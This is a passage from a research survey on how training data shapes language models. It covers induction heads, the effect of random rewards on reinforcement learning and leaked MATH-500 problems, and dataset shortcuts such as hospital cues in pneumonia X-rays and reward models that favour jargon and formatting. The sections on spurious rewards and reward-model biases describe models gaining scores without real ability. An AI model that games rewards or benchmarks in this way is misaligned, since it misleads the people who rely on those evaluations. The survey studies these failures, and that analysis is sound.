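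Small transformers followed this pattern. When the researchers added enough noise to make the items hard to memorize, in-context learning never faded. They conclude that in-context learning depends on how learnable the items are, and that frequency matters because it affects this. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorize where eight people live. When a prompt then gave one of these people a different city, the original model always answered from the prompt, while the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorized city. This shows that memorized facts can override the prompt in a real language model, but the experiment used only eight facts and doesn't show that ordinary pretraining ever has this effect.

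### Predicting when induction heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula that predicts when induction heads appear in a language model, which the results above don't provide. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text and saved each model at 30 points during training. They gave each saved model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. For each token in the copy, they measured how much each head attended to the token that came next in the original sequence. This score stays near zero at first, then climbs abruptly, and they took the start of the climb as the point when induction heads emerged.

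Two settings largely determined that moment: the batch size B, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. The fitted law for the number of updates is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.369 · C^0.616)

The table compares the law's values with the average of three runs for each of six settings. The original fit included one run from each setting, so the law's values are not forecasts.

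| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the law | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 |

With larger batches, the heads form after fewer updates but more text. At a context size of 1,024, they form after about 50 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and after more than 400 million with a batch size of 512.

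Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and reported a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation somewhat overstates the fit, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so the known product B × C appears on both sides and would by itself produce much of the correlation. A better test is to fit the law to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the law accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still very good for a formula with three constants.

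Model size had no detectable effect, with a fitted exponent of −0.003 (p = 0.97). The models above 350 million weights all came from Pythia, a public family of language models, and all used the same batch and context size. They are therefore good evidence that size doesn't matter but provide little evidence about the rest of the formula. If the finding holds for today's much larger models, training a small model with the same batch and context size as a large one would show when the heads will form in the large one.

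The three constants come from training runs, and nobody has derived them from the architecture or the statistics of English. They are also not very stable. Refitting the law to the six settings in the table, with three runs each, changes the exponent for batch size from 0.37 to 0.47. The law may also fail for long contexts. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens helped much less than the law predicts, and in another series of runs the heads seemed to form later at the longest contexts. The researchers suspect that a match becomes harder to find among so many tokens.

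### How often word pairs repeat

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, presumably because such short passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens. To test this, Aoyama and colleagues defined two statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of these four, A and E are followed by the same token as before, but B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows F, so the reliability is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

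They then generated text from the word-pair statistics of English, forced the two values to chosen levels, and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed above a fairly clear boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.5 the boundary lies at a reliability of 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.1 it lies at 0.37. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. In the second case, copying is a bad strategy because it is wrong nine times out of ten.

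In fully artificial text, induction heads did not form if each token was independent of the one before, even at the highest rates of repetition. Zipf's law made a difference only near the boundary, where heads formed only if the text also had word-like categories. So the Zipfian distribution that let both kinds of learning coexist in the image experiment is apparently not what produces induction heads.

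The boundary does not fit real text well. Aoyama and colleagues guess that the thresholds for English are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15, based on the context sizes at which heads begin to form. At a frequency of 0.2, their formula gives a reliability threshold of 0.29, about two to three times their guess.

With long contexts, ordinary text is probably well above any such threshold. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile complete a pair already seen in the same context. The number of induction heads a model forms also depends on its architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. These copied better than ordinary models, though in one test they formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

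### Parallel phrases and word associations

Besides exact repeats, text contains phrases that follow a similar template. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of such phrases in the same passage, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it got better at predicting a later one. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text.

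Damaging the parallels in the training text cut accuracy on nine in-context tasks by 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for damaging the same number of tokens at random. Damaging only the parallels that weren't exact repeats of token pairs still cut accuracy by 37.9%. The models could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning, so they had lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt rather than the ability to do it. However, the random endings used to damage the parallels also teach a model that parallels are misleading. The experiment therefore shows how to destroy an existing ability, and training from scratch on text without parallels might give a different result.

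Some apparent in-context learning needs much less. Wibisono and Wang proved that a model with no attention heads that ignores word order can complete lists of countries and capitals, because each country and its capital often occur in the same sentence. The proof assumes that every training sentence contains exactly one such pair and that training minimizes the squared error. When they trained the model on such sentences with the usual loss instead, its accuracy was zero, but it was perfect when some sentences contained no pair and others contained one or two. They attribute the difference to the loss function, and add that it matters little in practice because real text is unlikely to have such a pair in every sentence. Still, the result shows that a correct deduction can fail after a small change in its assumptions.

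### Could anyone have predicted it?

Apparently nobody predicted that language models would learn in context before OpenAI's researchers observed it in GPT-2 and GPT-3, in 2019 and 2020. By 2016, others had built networks that could learn this way, but they had trained the networks specifically to do it, using labels that changed from one sequence to the next. Researchers also discovered the mechanism by looking inside trained models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the concept of induction heads to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021.

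The relevant facts about text were available well before the transformer appeared in 2017. Zipf's book dates from 1949, and linguists had measured the burstiness of words by 2005. Even someone who had never seen those measurements could have guessed that a text about volcanoes will keep mentioning lava. But researchers didn't know how these statistics would affect what a transformer learns, and they found out only by training networks. This supports the last premise of the argument against deduction more than it supports the claim that learning the facts about text requires sampling it. Few people were trying to deduce the connection, though, so a better theorist might have managed it.

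A researcher with a new corpus, such as a collection of hospital records, could count how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat. If both values were high, it would be fairly safe to expect induction heads in any ordinary transformer with at least two layers. The fitted law would predict roughly when in training they would appear, as long as the vocabulary and training settings resembled those of the original runs. For values near the boundary, a small training run would be more reliable than the formula. Predicting which tasks the model will learn from a prompt is much harder. The best available method for finding the relevant parallels in the records uses an already trained language model, and no one has a formula that converts a count of those parallels into accuracy on a particular task.

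## How does pretraining data shape later gains in reasoning?

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of by imitating examples. In 2025 researchers found that the same procedure could leave one pretrained model twice as accurate as another of the same size.

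Many of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, say 16, and a checker gives a reward r of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The algorithm then scores every answer against its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand.

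Anyone who knows the algorithm can deduce that the gains depend on what the model already does, but not what that is, because it comes from pretraining.

### Habits such as checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning with PPO, a relative of GRPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

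The researchers used another language model to count instances of four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, even a version of Llama with 70 billion weights.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them before applying the same reinforcement learning. This Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. With placeholder text of the same length, accuracy stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone can't explain the gain.

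They then looked for the habits in pretraining text. Checking and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical web pages. From one collection they built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents with the habits and one from documents with almost none. A language model rewrote both sets into the same question-thought-answer format. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the first set but improved little after training on the second.

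The two sets had the same format and size, so this is good evidence that the habits themselves matter. But it comes from a single game, and *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) objects that such interventions have used small datasets and narrow tasks. The amount of text was also small compared with pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. A summary of the corpus could easily miss a few million tokens that change the outcome.

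### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
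|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But they almost never helped Llama or OLMo, a model family with public training data.

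Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. It got 60.9% of these answers right and 28.0% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) Under every substitute reward, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

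Forcing answers to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers rewarded only answers without code, the gain from the format reward disappeared but the gain on MATH-500 from incorrect rewards remained, so the habit of writing code is only part of the explanation.

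When rewards are coin tosses, A averages zero for every answer, so the rewards alone don't explain why training strengthens the model's habits. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, here to between 80% and 120% of its old value. With random rewards, clipping on average raises the probability of tokens that have fallen below the lower limit and reduces the probability of tokens that have risen above the upper one. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only push it up, while a token at 0.5 can be pushed either way. The model therefore becomes surer of whatever it already tended to write.

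Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the effect of clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary training signal. The calculation is less convincing than the runs, because a small but steady effect can outweigh a larger random signal that largely cancels out over many steps. Shao and colleagues had also seen performance rise or fall by chance in runs without clipping. They kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision and added that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

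### Had the test problems leaked?

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a test released in May 2025, after Qwen's training, neither model reproduced any of the problems. If so, random rewards might just make the model more likely to recite answers it had memorized.

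To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the pretraining data, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. Qwen improved steadily on these only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding the opposite of the correct answer quickly ruined performance.

Some of Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam. On the 2025 exam, which postdates the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that random rewards did not raise benchmark scores for a model whose developers had removed test problems from its public training data.

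But a leak can't explain everything. In *Mirage or Method?*, Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used puzzles about newly defined arithmetic operations, none of which the models could complete from a fragment. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised the scores further, to 82.4% and 76.0%. They conclude that poor rewards work where the model is already capable, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries.

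First-try accuracy would have been a poor predictor of how random rewards affected Qwen's scores. Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, compared with 27.2% on the operation puzzles, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points.

As a further counterexample, Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. This is weaker evidence against a leak than they suggest, because they also report signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the original Llama and the stronger model.

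Problems leaked into the pretraining data probably explain a large part of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, and skill acquired in pretraining explains some gains elsewhere. Wrong rewards can also do harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training a model entirely on answers verified to be wrong entrenched its errors. The model earned 149% more reward than one trained on correct answers, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

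### Experiments with known pretraining data

Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so these explanations rely on guesses about what it contains. Other researchers have pretrained models on text they chose and then applied reinforcement learning.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on general mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solutions are written in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions in ordinary prose. During reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, the models almost always settled on one format and dropped the others, usually within the first pass through the problems.

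The format a model would end up using most was hard to predict. A model with 150 million weights, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, at first used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%. It then switched to the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the initial percentages were similar and the TinyGSM format was again more accurate, but the model ended up mostly using the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell.

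The output format a model settled on also depended on its size. After pretraining on all three datasets, the model with 150 million parameters settled on TinyGSM code, while one with a billion parameters settled on prose. Extrapolating from the smaller model would therefore have given a wrong prediction for the larger one.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining copies of an existing model, Llama-3.2-3B, for 20 billion tokens, each on a different collection of mathematical web pages. Before reinforcement learning, the models' test scores differed only slightly. Afterwards, the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro had improved a great deal, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus had barely improved and its answers had degenerated into repetition.

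With 220 billion tokens of carefully chosen text, Llama models matched Qwen models of the same size after reinforcement learning. The original gap between the two families therefore probably came more from data than from architecture.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most tightly controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. In one experiment, nearly all the pretraining problems shared one kind of setting, such as animals in a zoo, and needed 2 to 20 arithmetic steps. The rest had a different setting, such as teachers in a school, and needed only two steps. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

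When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. With 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-step problems there, apparently because the simple examples gave reinforcement learning enough to build on. A researcher could check whether a dataset meets a threshold like this by counting documents, but Zhang and colleagues had to train models to find it, and it may be different for larger models or real text.

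### Can reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, then someone who fully understood the pretrained model could predict how far reinforcement learning could improve it. Some evidence supports the premise. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, so reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely. Much of the measured gain in short runs came from better formatting, though 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking.

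*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clear case to the contrary. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of a family of puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, even with 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Failing 128 times on every puzzle in the family comes close to proving that the model couldn't have solved them before this training. It would have learned almost nothing at the start from a simple right-or-wrong reward, since every answer would have scored zero.

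Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that both results can be true because reinforcement learning adds new abilities only when the training problems are slightly harder than those the model can reliably solve. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 steps, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems of familiar length, the models got better at solving them on the first try, but pass@128 did not improve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than any in pretraining. Problems with 17 to 20 steps were too hard for training on them to produce such gains.

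### Would reading the corpus have been enough?

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points but had little effect on OLMo. A researcher who knew the training algorithm but not the pretraining data would have expected random rewards to do nothing for either model. The researcher would also have had no reason to expect Qwen to end up twice as good as Llama at Countdown.

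Anyone with access to Qwen's corpus could have searched it for leaked MATH-500 problems and counted how many solutions used Python. Predicting whether writing code would help the model reach correct answers would have been harder. A fine-tuned version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers and got 21.0% of those right, compared with 40.0% of the rest, so writing code more often would have lowered its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues knew the whole corpus in their experiments, but they still could not have predicted from the proportions of each format which one would come to dominate.

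Sampling answers from the pretrained model is a better guide to later gains in reasoning than counting documents in the pretraining data. The samples show which habits the model has, how accurate each one is, and which problems it solves occasionally. Sampling takes far less compute than reinforcement learning, but it requires a fully pretrained model. It can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues' two small models gave similar mixtures of answers but diverged during later training, and Wang and colleagues' Llama models had similar scores before reinforcement learning but different scores after it. In both cases, the researchers learned the outcome only by running the later training.

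## Could the misleading shortcuts in datasets have been found before training?

The test problems that had probably leaked into Qwen's pretraining data made the model look better at mathematics than it was. A shortcut feature, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset but not in the situations the model is meant for, can mislead in a similar way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many separately reported failures of neural networks have the same underlying cause, which is that the networks rely on such patterns.

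*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the right answer during training, beyond what the core part provides, but adds none in deployment. Because this definition compares the distribution of the training data with that of the data in deployment, nobody can tell whether a pattern is a shortcut from the training data alone, without knowing something about the conditions in which people will use the model.

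### Why training favors shortcuts

Suppose a network learns to distinguish water birds from land birds using 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them, the background matches the bird, with water behind water birds and land behind land birds. In the new photographs it must label, the background matches only half the time. In 99% of photographs, old or new, the bird is clear enough to identify correctly without the background.

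A network that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training photographs but only 50% of the new ones, no better than chance. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same collection wouldn't expose the problem, because the background matches in about 95% of those too.

The bird is the better cue, but the network may still learn to rely on the background. With the usual loss, each photograph's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, which starts at about 0.5. Suppose the network learns the background first and gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that the background suggests. The probability of the wrong answer is then 0.05 for each of the 950 matching photographs and 0.95 for each of the other 50, an average of 0.095. The training signal for recognizing birds has fallen by about four fifths, and it falls further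 if the network memorizes the 50 exceptions.

This explanation works only if the background is easier to learn than the bird. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call how easily a feature is learned its "availability" and how reliably it indicates the label its "predictivity". They trained a standard image network on bird photographs much like those in the example. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much further than it would have for a statistically ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color raised accuracy again.

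They also proved that two-layer networks with a common nonlinear step are biased towards available features, while those without nonlinear steps are not. In their formula, the nonlinear network relies most on the feature with the largest a × μ, where a is the feature's scale in the input, which stands for availability, and μ rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the network relies more on the less predictive feature once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other.

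The proof relies on some simplifications, such as a very wide network and tightly clustered data, but it is a deduction from the network's design and gives good reason to expect shortcuts in general. It can't identify the shortcuts in a particular set of photographs unless someone can measure the availability of features such as a watery background. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define than predictivity, and lists several competing definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the right answer, so availability and predictivity may not be separate quantities.

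### Recognizing the hospital from an X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

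The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Its score on the two sets combined could be higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Recognizing the hospital was therefore a good way to rank the combined patients by how likely they were to have pneumonia.

The hospital was also easy to recognize from the X-ray. A network trained to identify it was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

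To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

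A count would have revealed the danger before any training. Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, and of the 138,648 without it, 79.9% came from NIH. Suppose someone ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one without looking at any of them. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

0.915 × 0.799 + ½ (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set, a check they added only after outside review of the analysis.

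The count doesn't show that a network can recognize the hospital from the pixels, though someone who knew the equipment might have guessed that it could. At Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without a single error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's machines stored images with black and white reversed. Looking at a few dozen images from each department would have revealed this without training a network.

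### Answering from half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed premises to paid workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a test that withholds information a model should need. The classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common class gets 34.3%, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset.

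To find the telltale words, they scored each word's association with each class by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = ln [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

With three equally common classes, a word spread evenly over them scores 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The researchers added 100 to every count to keep rare words off the top of the list. With that change, a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, scores only about 0.02.

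"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction, presumably because negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. Length was informative too, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The instructions may have caused some of the patterns. Their example of a sentence implied by "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of implication.

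The SNLI team could have computed these scores before anyone trained on the data. But even the most predictive words were rare, so a list of them would not have shown how serious the problem was. Measuring that required a classifier that added up many weak cues, which took little compute to train.

The researchers also tested full models separately on the examples that the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the models relied on shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models, so having machines write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem.

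### Telling image collections apart

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that a program could identify which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger collections that were supposed to be more diverse. They trained a network on a million images from each of three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

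Traces of file compression don't explain the result, because the network was still 68.4% accurate when Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Memorization doesn't explain it either, because accuracy on new images was no better than chance when they drew three random samples from a single collection and treated them as separate datasets.

Before learning the result, nine of the participants with computer vision experience estimated how well a network would do. Two said 60%, six said 80% and one said 90%, so most came close. They were much worse at explaining how the network could do it. Some suggested that DataComp images tend to have white backgrounds, which one can count, but others named the presence of people, which is common in all three collections. Liu and He concluded that the form of the bias was still largely unclear, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*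 (2024) later tried to identify it.

No known count would have predicted the 84.7%, but a network with only 7,000 weights came close, reaching 72.4%. Differences between collections become shortcuts only when the labels also differ, as they did between the two hospitals.

### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested their proposal that such changes work because they alter patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

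1. Train an ordinary network on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say cat.
3. Adjust the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the image as a cat.
4. Label the image "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal, correctly labeled images.

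Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person, yet the second network got 63.3% of the normal images right. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. In a stricter version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible contents consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

These patterns also work on new photographs of the same kind but fail when someone deliberately alters the image, so they aren't shortcuts in the full sense. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if its average product with the label is high enough. That average is easy to compute for a feature that someone can write down, but nobody could write these down, so the researchers needed a trained network to isolate them.

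Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary image features, which should also help with other kinds of learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. If so, searching the data would not reveal those blind spots.

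### Shortcuts found in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed that language models can treat sentence structure as a sign of the topic. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model got 94% right when a prompt used the familiar pattern and 40% when it used a pattern from another topic. The model still got 93% right when they replaced words in the familiar pattern with their opposites.

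In the best-known example, a model answered "France" to the prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". That result was not typical of the experiment, in which nonsense wording of this kind cut the largest model's accuracy to 13%. Models that the researchers had not fine-tuned also showed signs of relying on grammatical structure. A researcher with the training data could count how often each grammatical pattern occurs in each subject, but would first have to think of doing so.

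Counting how often a feature appears in preferred answers can reveal little about the size of its effect, as reward models show. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of four such models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, a preference that looks harmless.

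The researchers then rewrote answers to add one such feature at a time and compared the models' choices with those of new human judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases for jargon, but in only about 15% for lists. The imbalance in the data was stronger for lists than for jargon, so ranking the two risks by counting would have put them in the wrong order.

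Removing an imbalance can also backfire. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older model scored long answers higher. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalized length instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Similarly, Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two classes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model tends to shift training pressure onto other biases.

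*RoentMod* (2025) used artificially edited chest X-rays to test models that diagnose several conditions at once. The results indicate that such models may treat one condition as evidence of another. Counting how often two diagnoses occur together is easy, but checking whether the models used that correlation required the edited images.

### How much can cheap audits find?

Someone with the data but no full-sized trained model could have found most of these shortcuts, or at least strong warnings of them. The table sorts them by the least demanding method that would probably have worked.

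| Method | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Counting or looking at examples | Pneumonia rates by hospital; reversed X-ray images; negation and length in SNLI; grammatical patterns by subject; lists in preferred answers |
| A small or single-purpose model | The combined strength of many weak word cues; how easily a network can recognize a hospital or an image collection |
| A full model, tested outside its training conditions | Patterns invisible to people; the strong effect of jargon on reward models; penalties for long correct answers |

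Such audits are now fairly common. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) has a checklist for developers that includes tabulating labels against background information, such as which instruments appear in which procedures. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes the use of dataset classifiers on driving scenes, license plates, text and 15 collections of brain scans.

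The main difficulty with counting is choosing what to count. Checking single words is not enough, because two words can each be evenly spread over the classes while their combination predicts the label. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 62 million of them would appear to be linked to a label by chance. *UNMASK* (2026) narrows the search by having a language model propose rules that a computer can check against each text. It then tests whether a trained classifier relies on those rules.

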